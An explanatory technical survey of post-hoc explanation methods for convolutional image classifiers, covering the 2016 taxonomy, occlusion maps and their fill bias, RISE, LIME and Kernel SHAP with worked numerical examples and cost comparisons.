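# Three families of post-hoc explanation for trained neural networks: input modification, deconvolution and input reconstruction

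## The three families and the terms of the comparison

Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network responds to without changing the network. It is needed because a trained image classifier returns only a list of scores, and a high score for "saxophone" does not show whether the instrument, the player's hands or the stage behind them produced it. Researchers change the input and observe the output, trace an activation back to the pixels, or build an input that produces a given activation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün et al., 2016) calls these three families input modification, deconvolutional and input reconstruction methods, respectively.

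### What a convolutional classifier computes

Most of the methods were developed for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers built from small sliding filters. VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, is typical. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. It outputs 1,000 class scores, one for each category in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs.

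A filter is a small grid of weights, 3 by 3 in VGG-16, with a separate grid for each colour. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. Then it slides the filter one step and repeats the calculation. The results form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so it makes 64 feature maps. The second layer's filters slide over those maps instead of the pixels. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the side of the output grid as ⌊(i + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1, where i is the side of the input, k the side of the filter, p the width of a border of zeros around the input, and s the length of each step. With i = 224, k = 3, p = 1 and s = 1, the output side is also 224, so these convolutions don't shrink the grid.

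Next, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 window, which halves the grid's height and width. Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts in the image, but it discards the exact position of whatever caused the largest number. VGG-16 pools five times, which shrinks the grid from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7.

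The last three layers are fully connected, which means that every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below, and the units are no longer arranged in a grid of positions. The final layer holds the class scores. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second score falls from 1 to 0, the first probability rises to 0.79, although the first score has not changed. Because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by suppressing the other classes, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, recommend maximising the score instead when building an image to excite a class.

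A *unit* is one neuron, one channel of a layer, or one class score. A *layer code* is the full set of activations that a layer produces for one input. Training sets all the weights and is slow. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took about twelve days on one graphics card to train an eight-layer classifier on 1.3 million images. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a forward pass, which is one run of the network on one image, is quick.

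A backward pass sends a signal the other way, from a chosen unit down to the pixels. When the signal is the gradient, it gives the rate at which the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly on its own. Dumoulin and Visin's guide shows why the two directions take about the same amount of computation. A convolution is multiplication by a matrix C. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 4 by 4 input, C turns 16 numbers into 4 and has 36 entries that can differ from zero, nine weights for each of the four outputs. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of C, which has the same 36 entries with rows and columns swapped. Training also calculates a gradient for every weight, which an explanation method can skip.

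### The taxonomy of 2016

Some networks are built to be explainable. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* uses the term ante hoc for models that a person can follow parameter by parameter from input to prediction. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe networks trained to give an explanation along with each answer. Post-hoc methods instead explain an already trained network without changing it. Ras and colleagues also describe distillation, which trains a second, simpler model to imitate the network's answers. Distillation also leaves the network unchanged, but it falls outside the three families because a person inspects the imitation rather than the network itself.

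Grün and colleagues sorted methods by both goal and algorithm. Input modification, in their terms, treats the network as a black box. The user alters the input and measures how the output or an intermediate layer changes. Their main example is Zeiler and Fergus's technique of covering parts of the image with a grey square.

Deconvolutional methods treat the network as a white box and use its structure. They start from the activation of interest, compute how much each unit in the next layer down contributed to it, and repeat this until they reach the pixels. The taxonomy puts five methods in this family: the deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus, plain gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and class activation mapping. Grün and colleagues found that these methods differ mainly in how they pass values back through ReLU and convolutional layers, although their inventors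 describe them in quite different language. Class activation mapping fits the family only loosely, because it adds up the last feature maps, weighted by their connections to the class score, and does not continue down to the pixels.

Input reconstruction methods produce an image that either excites a unit as strongly as possible or yields the same activations as a given photograph. Most adjust the pixels by gradient steps. One older variant replaces patches of the photograph with patches from other images that produce the same activations. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) instead trains a second network to turn a layer's activations back into images.

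Grün and colleagues presented the taxonomy at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2016, together with FeatureVis, an open-source library for MatConvNet, a MATLAB toolbox for convolutional networks. FeatureVis offered occlusion with an adjustable box and step, three rules for sending values back through ReLU layers and two rules for convolutional layers, and gradient-based reconstruction with a choice of penalties to keep the images recognisable.

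They used it to run guided backpropagation on four well-known classifiers whose top-1 error (how often the first guess is wrong) ranged from 41.8% for AlexNet, the oldest, to 23.4% for ResNet-101. They reported that the more accurate networks gave more sharply focused pictures. This is little more than an observation to follow up, because the published comparison shows only two images, a wombat and a space shuttle, and the reader judges sharpness by eye.

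### Other places to draw the lines

Later surveys group these methods differently. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) lists four groups because it splits reconstruction into code inversion and activation maximisation. Code inversion records one layer's code for a real photograph, then synthesises an image with a similar code. Comparing the two images shows which features the layer has kept. Activation maximisation produces an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, without starting from a photograph.

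There is a good case for separating inversion from activation maximisation, since inversion shows what a layer retains of a particular image, while activation maximisation shows what a unit responds to most strongly in general. Ras and colleagues make a related point, writing that activation maximisation does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions. The case for keeping the two together is that both usually start from some image and improve it by gradient steps, and the best-known inversion method was developed directly from an activation maximisation method.

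Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also have a category called input modification, but theirs is wider. They include synthesised images along with masks and noise, because the optimiser modifies an image until a unit responds. Their other two categories are backpropagation-based methods and class activation mapping, which fits loosely in the 2016 taxonomy.

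Ras and colleagues divide visualisation methods by their use of gradients, into perturbation-based and backpropagation-based groups. Activation maximisation and the deconvnet both fall in the second group. A tutorial from PyTorch, the software framework for neural networks, similarly separates perturbation-based from gradient-based attribution. Qin and colleagues omit input modification and add network dissection, which matches units to labelled concepts such as textures and objects.

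None of these schemes is wrong, but readers who move between surveys have to check what each label covers. The 2016 scheme is practical for comparing how much computation and model access the methods need, because it classifies them by what the user has to do: submit altered images, send a signal back through the network, or construct an image. Its third class is the weakest because it groups activation maximisation with code inversion, which uses similar techniques for a different purpose.

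### What "deconvolution" means

In signal processing, deconvolution means undoing a known convolution, for instance to recover a sharp photograph from a blurred one. In deep learning, the word usually means a transposed convolution, which multiplies by the transpose of the convolution's matrix C and does not generally recover the input. For example, a filter that adds neighbours turns the input (1, 2, 3) into (3, 5). The transposed convolution adds each output value back to the two positions it came from, giving (3, 8, 5), which has the same length as the input but differs from it at every position. No method could recover the input from the output alone, because the input (2, 1, 4) also gives (3, 5).

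Dumoulin and Visin advise against the word for this reason. *Is the deconvolution layer the same as a convolutional layer?* (2016) traces the word to Matthew Zeiler's papers on deconvolutional networks and to Caffe, an early software library that adopted it. The paper also lists other names for the same layer, including transposed, fractional, sub-pixel, backward and up-convolutional. The advice has had limited effect. *Weighted Reverse Convolution for Feature Upsampling* (2026) still points out that deconvolution in deep networks often means transposed convolution, "which is not the true inverse of convolution".

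The deconvnet has the same problem. Zeiler first proposed deconvolutional networks for learning features without labels. In 2013 he and Fergus attached one to a trained classifier to examine it, using transposed versions of the classifier's own filters. They call the step that reverses pooling an approximate inverse, and even this approximation requires the position of each maximum, which the deconvnet stores from the forward pass. Its output therefore depends on the photograph as well as on the activation being studied.

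Dosovitskiy and Brox warn readers not to confuse their inversion method, which uses up-convolutional networks, with the deconvnet. An up-convolutional layer enlarges a feature map by putting zeros between its values and then convolves it, which is a form of transposed convolution. The network learns new weights from pairs of codes and images and receives only the layer code, whereas a deconvnet needs no training and also uses the stored positions. The term "deconvolutional methods" is only a family name, covering every rule for sending a signal from an activation back to the input, including plain gradients.

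### Cost, detail and access

For a fair comparison, this section measures compute in forward passes of one trained classifier on one image of 224 by 224 pixels. A backward pass counts as about one forward pass, so sending a signal back once takes about 2 passes, including the forward pass before it. A method that improves an image by gradient steps takes about 2 passes per step, or about 1,000 for 500 steps. Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input* that occlusion takes a forward pass for each position of the mask, ideally one per pixel. That would be 50,176 passes for one image.

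Counting passes makes the result independent of the graphics card and roughly independent of the size of the network. However, the count doesn't reflect that a machine can process many masked images in parallel, whereas gradient steps must run one after another. It also leaves out the training of a second network like Dosovitskiy and Brox's, which happens once and has to be reported alongside the number of passes per image.

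Detail here means both spatial resolution and whether the result shows location or content. Alsallakh and colleagues describe occlusion maps as usually coarse and maps from backward methods as fine-grained, down to the single pixel. The network's design also limits resolution. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 work on a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell of a map made at that depth stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. An attribution map, which scores each part of the image by its contribution to the output or its influence on it, may mark the region around a dog's head without showing whether the network responded to the fur, the eyes or the outline. A synthesised image can show the texture or shape that excites a unit, but it may not correspond to any place in a real photograph.

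A detailed, crisp picture can still misrepresent the network's computation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, as opposed to looking plausible to a person.

Access means what the user must be able to obtain. Four kinds matter:

- With score access the user can submit inputs and read output scores. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, from the documentation of an explanation library for PyTorch, lists occlusion as applicable to any model, neural or not. Watching an intermediate layer while altering the input takes more than this.
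- Access to one layer's code lets the user read that layer's activations for chosen inputs, without weights or gradients. It is enough for Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained inverter, which can therefore handle image descriptors that have no usable gradient.
- White-box access covers the weights, the activations of every layer and the gradients. Some methods also need particular parts in the network. Captum notes that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet make sense only for models with ReLUs, because both work by overriding the gradient there.
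- Training data is a separate requirement that can come on top of any of the others. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their inverters on the ImageNet training set, while a plain gradient needs only the one image under study.

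## Covering parts of an image with a square

The most direct way to find out which parts of a photograph a classifier depends on is to hide each part in turn. Zeiler and Fergus used this method, called occlusion, in 2013 to find out whether their network located the object in an image or guessed the label from the surroundings. Occlusion requires only the classifier's output scores.

The user places a grey square over the top left corner of the image, runs the network and records the probability of the correct class. The user then moves the square a few pixels and repeats the process, working along each row and down the image. The recorded probabilities form a grid, with one value for each position of the square. This grid, plotted in colour, is an attribution map. Its lowest values mark the regions that the prediction depended on most.

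Zeiler and Fergus published three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. They also recorded the network's first guess at each position of the square, which changed to "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible. In a picture labelled "car wheel", the probability of that label dropped most when the square hid the wheel. The third picture contained several objects besides an Afghan hound, and the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. The first guess became "mortarboard" or "academic gown" at some positions, depending on what the square hid.

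Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network localises objects rather than relying only on the broad scene. Each example is clear, but three images are weak evidence for a claim about 1,000 classes. Because softmax probabilities depend on every class's score, the Pomeranian map also doesn't show whether the score for "tennis ball" rose or the dog's score just fell. Recording the scores as well would show which happened.

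### Checking a projection, and five dog faces

Zeiler and Fergus also used the square to test the projections, which are the pictures their deconvnet produces. For each photograph they picked the channel with the strongest response in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, and recorded its total activity at every position of the square. The activity dropped strongly when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. This is good evidence that the projection shows the region the channel responds to, since occlusion does not use the deconvnet. It is weaker evidence that the shapes in the projection are correct, because a grey square removes everything beneath it at once.

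The same comparison showed that the strongest channel does not necessarily decide the class. In the car picture, that channel responded to text on the car, while the class probability depended mainly on the wheel.

A further experiment, included in the 2013 preprint but not in the 2014 conference version, tested whether the network treats the same part of different dogs in the same way. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and hid the same part of the face in each, for example the left eye. For each image and layer, they computed the change in the layer code, ε = x − x̃, where x is the code of the original image and x̃ that of the covered one. They kept only the sign of each entry and counted the entries where the signs differed between two dogs. If hiding the eye changes four activations by (2, −1, 3, −1) in one dog and by (1, −2, −1, −3) in another, the signs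 differ at one entry in four, a score of 0.25. A lower score means a more consistent change.

| Hidden part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

At layer 5, hiding an eye changed the code more consistently than hiding a random part of the dog. Zeiler and Fergus interpret this as a sign that the network implicitly matches parts across images, although nobody trained it to. The result for the nose is less certain because its range overlaps the range for random regions. At layer 7 the differences almost disappeared, and Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

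The sample is small, since five dogs make only ten pairs. Part of the effect may also come from where the eyes are in the image. Layer 5 still has a grid of positions, and in frontal portraits the eyes tend to lie in similar places, so hiding them would disturb similar cells of the grid whatever the network had learned about eyes. A stricter control would have covered random regions in matching places in all five photographs.

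### The cost of a map

Let the image have side n, the square side k, and let the square move s pixels at a time. Its left edge can stand at 0, s, 2s and so on, up to n − k, which gives (n − k)/s + 1 positions in a row, rounded down if necessary. There are as many rows as positions in a row, so the number of forward passes is

((n − k)/s + 1)²

plus one for the uncovered image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels:

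| Side of square | Step | Forward passes | Share of the image hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 625 | 2.0% |
| 11 | 3 | 5,184 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1 | 50,176 | 0.002% |

The number of passes depends more on the step than on the size of the square. With a 32-pixel square, halving the step to 4 pixels raises the number of passes almost fourfold, to 2,401, but the square blurs the map as much as before. Suppose the score depends only on one small spot away from the border, such as a dog's eye. With a step of 8 pixels, the square covers any given pixel of that spot at 16 different positions. The score falls at all of them, so the map shows a blob about 32 pixels wide.

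A smaller square shrinks the blob but also hides less evidence. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel of a face added 0.001 to it, the 32-pixel-wide square would lower the score by 1.02, the 11-pixel-wide square by 0.12 and a single-pixel square by 0.001. In a real network, hiding one pixel can have no effect on the score, because it often leaves the output of max pooling unchanged. The single-pixel map, which takes the most computation, can therefore also be the hardest to read.

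### Random patches

The small square with a step of 3 comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They used occlusion to measure a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that influences it. They selected the K images that activated the unit most from about 200,000 photographs, roughly half of objects and half of scenes. They covered each image with an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels at about 5,000 positions, consistent with the formula, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. Then they centred the resulting maps on the place where the unit had responded most and averaged them.

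In the last pooling layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, the measured fields averaged 72 pixels wide, though the architecture allows a unit to draw on a square 195 pixels wide. In the first pooling layer, the measured width was 17.8 pixels, close to the 19 the architecture allows. An 11-pixel patch may be too small to register faint influences at the margin, so the measured width is best read as the region where most of the influence lies. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Finding the images that excite each unit would take one pass for each of the 200,000 photographs, and testing ten images for one unit would then take about 50,000 more.

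Grün and colleagues suggest that random pixels might be better than plain grey. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a square of one colour can affect the output unpredictably, and random values are less likely to add a feature by accident. In experiments with their own library, they found that the colour of the square affects which regions appear important.

### The square as a new feature

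A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing its pixels with other values. This can create an edge that the photograph doesn't contain. For example, a filter that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour to the right gives (0, 0, 0) on a row of equal pixels, (5, 5, 5, 5). If a square replaces the last two pixels with zeros, the row becomes (5, 5, 0, 0) and the filter gives (0, 5, 0). Because the network responds to this new edge, the change in its score reflects both losing the hidden content and adding the square.

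In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier with fifty layers. With half of each image black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network quickly changed its prediction even when they removed the least relevant patches first. They also tested LIME, which hides regions of an image in many combinations and scores each region from the results. They ran it with eight fill colours, and the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen regions would.

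The error can favour a particular class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that correctly labelled a complete scan "tumor". Blackening irrelevant regions changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A map built from such results would wrongly show those regions as containing evidence of a tumour.

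These results matter most for methods that hide much of the image at once. Sridhar and colleagues observe that the distortion is strongly correlated with the share of the input removed, and a single 32-pixel square hides only 2% of the image. An ordinary occlusion map should therefore be distorted less than a LIME explanation, but the colour effect that Grün and colleagues found shows that it is still affected.

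A fill can also fail by changing too little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, treats the choice of fill as a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and notes that black pixels are themselves features. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes the consequence for integrated gradients, which multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a fill. Where the two match, the attribution is zero, even if the region matters. Similarly, in occlusion, a black square over a black dog's muzzle barely changes the image, so the muzzle comes out as unimportant.

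### Choosing a better fill

Blurring keeps the rough colours of the region and avoids a hard-edged hole. *Hide and Seek* (2026) writes the covered image as

x̃ = M ⊙ fill(x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

where M is 1 inside the hidden region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Its fills include a strong blur, black, white and a shift of hue, and the method selects the one that best suits the concept under study. White is there for things that are nearly black already. The hue shift changes the colour and leaves edges and texture alone, so it tests a narrower question than a black square does: whether the network uses the colour of the region, as opposed to anything in it.

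Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, use such fills in LIME and report better explanations than with fixed colours, which leave visible artefacts. In medical imaging, according to *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers have replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which comes close to showing the image as it would look without the lesion. But inpainting requires running the generative model as well as the classifier for each position of the square. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion fills scattered single pixels poorly, so the method uses patches of 16 pixels.

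*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the user hides the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again. The score stays the same, so the map wrongly shows the background as irrelevant. Hiding the dog makes the problem worse, because the model fills that gap with snow too.

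Picard and colleagues compared eleven fills on two criteria: how much a fill lowers the network's scores, and how far it pushes the image from the training data, measured as the distance between network activations for the image and for the nearest training example. No existing fill did well on both. When a fill covered the whole image, the classifier still predicted some class with confidence in most cases, so a fill that looks empty to a person still carries information for the network. They propose synthesising a fill that brings the activations feeding the final layer to zero. They report a better balance between the two criteria, but the method needs access to the network's internals, and occlusion's main practical advantage is that it normally doesn't.

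Other ways to reduce the bias from covering change the network or its output. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, called tokens, and can run without some of them, so the user can delete a region instead of painting over it. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias. For ResNet-50, they had to retrain the network with half the patches blacked out. This helped, but the resulting map explains the retrained network rather than the original. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction to the output scores, so that a covered image tends to receive the class the network gave the original image. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but the map then describes the network and the correction together.

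For an existing convolutional classifier, the safeguard that needs the least computation is to draw the map with several different fills, such as grey, blur and random pixels, and rely only on regions that stand out in all of them. With these three fills, a 32-pixel square and a step of 8 pixels, this takes 1,875 passes through the network.

### Evidence that occurs twice

When an image contains the same evidence in two places, covering one of them can leave the score unchanged, whatever the square is filled with. For example, let a and b be 1 when the left and right wheels of a car are visible and 0 when they are hidden. A network can use a single ReLU to compute the score for "car" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). This score is 1 if either wheel is visible, so covering only one wheel doesn't change it.

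| Hidden | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an image shows two wheels and the network gives its full score if either is visible. A square that covers one wheel at a time never lowers the score, so the map is blank even though the score depends only on the wheels. The opposite error occurs when the network needs both wheels, as with the score ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are 1 for a visible wheel and 0 for a hidden one. Covering either wheel then lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to twice the original score.

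Softmax produces a milder version of the problem. Suppose each wheel adds 5 to the score for "car", and the only other class has a score of 0. With both wheels visible, the probability of "car" is 0.99995. Hiding both wheels lowers it to 0.5, but hiding one lowers it only to 0.993, so a map of probabilities would barely show either wheel. Mapping the scores instead easily fixes this part of the problem, because hiding either wheel lowers the score by 5.

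To detect true redundancy, the user has to hide several places at once. Testing every pair of the 625 positions would take 195,000 passes. Zhou and colleagues used a search that needs fewer passes, though for a different purpose. They divided a photograph into segments, removed the segment that lowered the correct class's score least, and repeated this until the network got the class wrong. With 20 segments, this takes at most 210 passes. The segments left just before the mistake were roughly the minimum the network needed to classify the photograph correctly, and in 87% of bedroom photographs they included the bed.

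On the car, this search would remove one wheel without harming the prediction and then keep the other. It would find evidence that the sliding square misses entirely, but the result would not show that the removed wheel could have served equally well. Random masks that hide many regions at once can also hide both wheels together, but they cover far more of the image, which brings back the fill problem in its stronger form.

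## Averaging over many random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), an attribution method based on random masks. The user applies thousands of random masks to a photograph, one at a time, records the class score for each masked image, and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it was visible. Like occlusion, RISE needs access only to the model's scores.

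### How RISE makes a map

Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask from a coarse grid rather than hiding pixels independently. Small changes to scattered pixels can change a network's score sharply, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible pixel masks, far too many to sample well. They set each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 1 or 0 with equal probability, then enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring values so that the mask has no sharp edges. From the enlarged mask they cut a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset, so that the cell borders don't fall in the same places in every mask.

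Multiplying the image by the mask leaves some regions unchanged, blackens others and dims the pixels in between. The importance of pixel λ is then

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where I is the image, Mᵢ the i-th of N masks, f the class score and E[M] the average mask value, here 0.5. If masks held only zeros and ones, this would estimate the mean score of the images in which the pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this reading ignores the intermediate values that enlarging the mask creates.

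In the earlier example of a car whose score is 1 if either wheel is visible, the sliding square gave a blank map. Suppose instead that random masks show each wheel half the time, independently of the other. The mean score is 1 when a given wheel is visible and 0.75 when a patch of sky is visible, so both wheels get higher values than the sky. The sky gets 0.75 although it has no effect on the score, so only the differences between values in a RISE map are meaningful.

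The drawback is that RISE hides half the image on average, and Jain and colleagues saw ResNet-50's predictions collapse when they blacked out that much of an image. RISE avoids the hard borders of the patches in that study, but its hidden regions are still black.

### What Petsiuk and colleagues found

Petsiuk et al. generated RISE maps using 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, numbers they chose by trial. They compared these maps with those from other methods, including Grad-CAM, which requires gradients and one layer's activations. The comparison on ImageNet used two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and measures the area under the curve of class probability, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order and measures the same area, so a higher score is better.

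| Method | Passes | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, 64 pixels wide | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | about 2 | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 8,000 or 4,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best result in every column, but on ResNet-50 it used 18 times as many passes as the sliding square and eight times as many as LIME. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method would do best with the same number of passes. RISE's lead over LIME in VGG-16 deletion was also only 0.003, and its score varied by about 0.0025 between runs.

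Another test measured how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, RISE scored 87.3% with VGG-16, against 80.0% for the best white-box method in the comparison. With ResNet-50 it scored 88.9%, slightly below class activation mapping's 90.6%.

Such a map can help explain a network's mistake. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. This would be easy to check, but they leave it as a guess.

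### Why the noise fades slowly

Each pixel's value is an average over a random sample of masks. The variances of independent samples add, so if the scores of the masked images have standard deviation σ, the sum of n scores has variance nσ² and their mean has variance σ²/n. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√n. With 4,000 masks, a given pixel is visible in about 2,000, so n is about 2,000. If σ is 0.3, the error is about 0.0067, and halving it takes 16,000 masks.

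The formula above adds some noise because it divides by each pixel's expected visibility instead of its actual visibility. Suppose every masked image scored 0.5. The map should be flat, but a pixel visible in 2,050 of the 4,000 masks would get 0.5125, and one visible in 1,950 would get 0.4875. Dividing by each pixel's actual visibility removes this noise without running the network again.

*GeoXplain* (2026), which applies RISE to weather-forecasting networks, compared maps made from independent sets of masks. The average correlation between two maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. These figures fit the square-root rule closely. If the noise variance is proportional to 1/N, the correlation is N/(N + k) for some constant k. The result at 1,024 masks gives a k of about 482, which predicts a correlation of 0.06 at 32 masks, as measured, and 0.89 at 4,000. The test covered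 only nine cases, and k will differ between networks and images.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size. Researchers still use RISE in much the same form. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran it with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, as a control for methods that depend on a network's design.

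### LIME: fitting a linear model

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is two years older than RISE. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any classifier, including those for text. On an image it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Keep a random selection of segments, grey out the others and record the class score. Repeat this N times.
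3. Give each altered image a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ here sets how quickly the weight falls. Images with little greyed out therefore count most.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d to the scores, where zᵢ is 1 if segment i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The procedure first selects K segments and then fits their weights by least squares.

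The weights wᵢ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a picture for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. With K set to 10, the segments for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which made it understandable that the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Each explanation took about ten minutes in 2016.

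They also tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but the students answered the same questions twice, and a second look alone may have helped. Snow is also an unusually easy cue to see in a picture.

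LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the segments it divides the image into. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". No segment is responsible for that label, so no set of segment weights explains it. LIME's linear model also fits badly where the score depends on combinations of segments, but the user can measure how badly it fits on the altered images.

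### Kernel SHAP and Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's linear fit and replaced its weights. They took the new weights from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are segments and the payoff is the class score. Start with everything hidden, reveal the segments one at a time, and credit each with the rise in the score when it appears. A segment's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For d segments this is

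φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of segments that leave out segment i, and f(S) is the score with only S visible.

A picture of a dog might be divided into three segments: face, body and grass. Shown alone, the face scores 5, the body 4 and the grass 0. The network's output is the highest score among the visible segments, as it would be after max pooling.

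| Order of appearance | Face adds | Body adds | Grass adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, body, grass | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Face, grass, body | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Body, face, grass | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Body, grass, face | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grass, face, body | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass, body, face | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The values add up to 5, the score of the complete image. Kernel SHAP gets them without listing the orders. It fits LIME's linear model, but gives an image with s of its d segments visible the weight

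(d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from d. With three segments, the six partly hidden images all get a weight of 1/3. For the complete and the fully hidden image the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the fit has to match these two scores exactly. That forces w₀ = 0 and makes the three weights add up to 5. Under these conditions the squared error is

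(1/3) · [ (5 − w₁)² + (w₁ − 1)² + (4 − w₂)² + w₂² + 2w₃² ]

and it is smallest at w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2 and w₃ = 0, the Shapley values.

The same picture shows how the methods so far differ:

| Method | Face | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: fall in score when hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE: mean score when visible | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| LIME with a very narrow weighting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME with equal weights | 3 | 2 | 0 |
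| Kernel SHAP | 3 | 2 | 0 |

When LIME's weighting is so narrow that only nearly complete images matter, it reproduces occlusion and misses the body. With equal weights it matches the Shapley values here, but its constant w₀ is 1, so the linear model predicts 6 for an image that scores 5. The weightings of LIME and Kernel SHAP differ more with more segments. With 15 segments, Kernel SHAP gives an image with one segment visible, or one hidden, about 1,700 times the weight of an image with seven visible, whereas LIME gives an image less weight the more of it is hidden.

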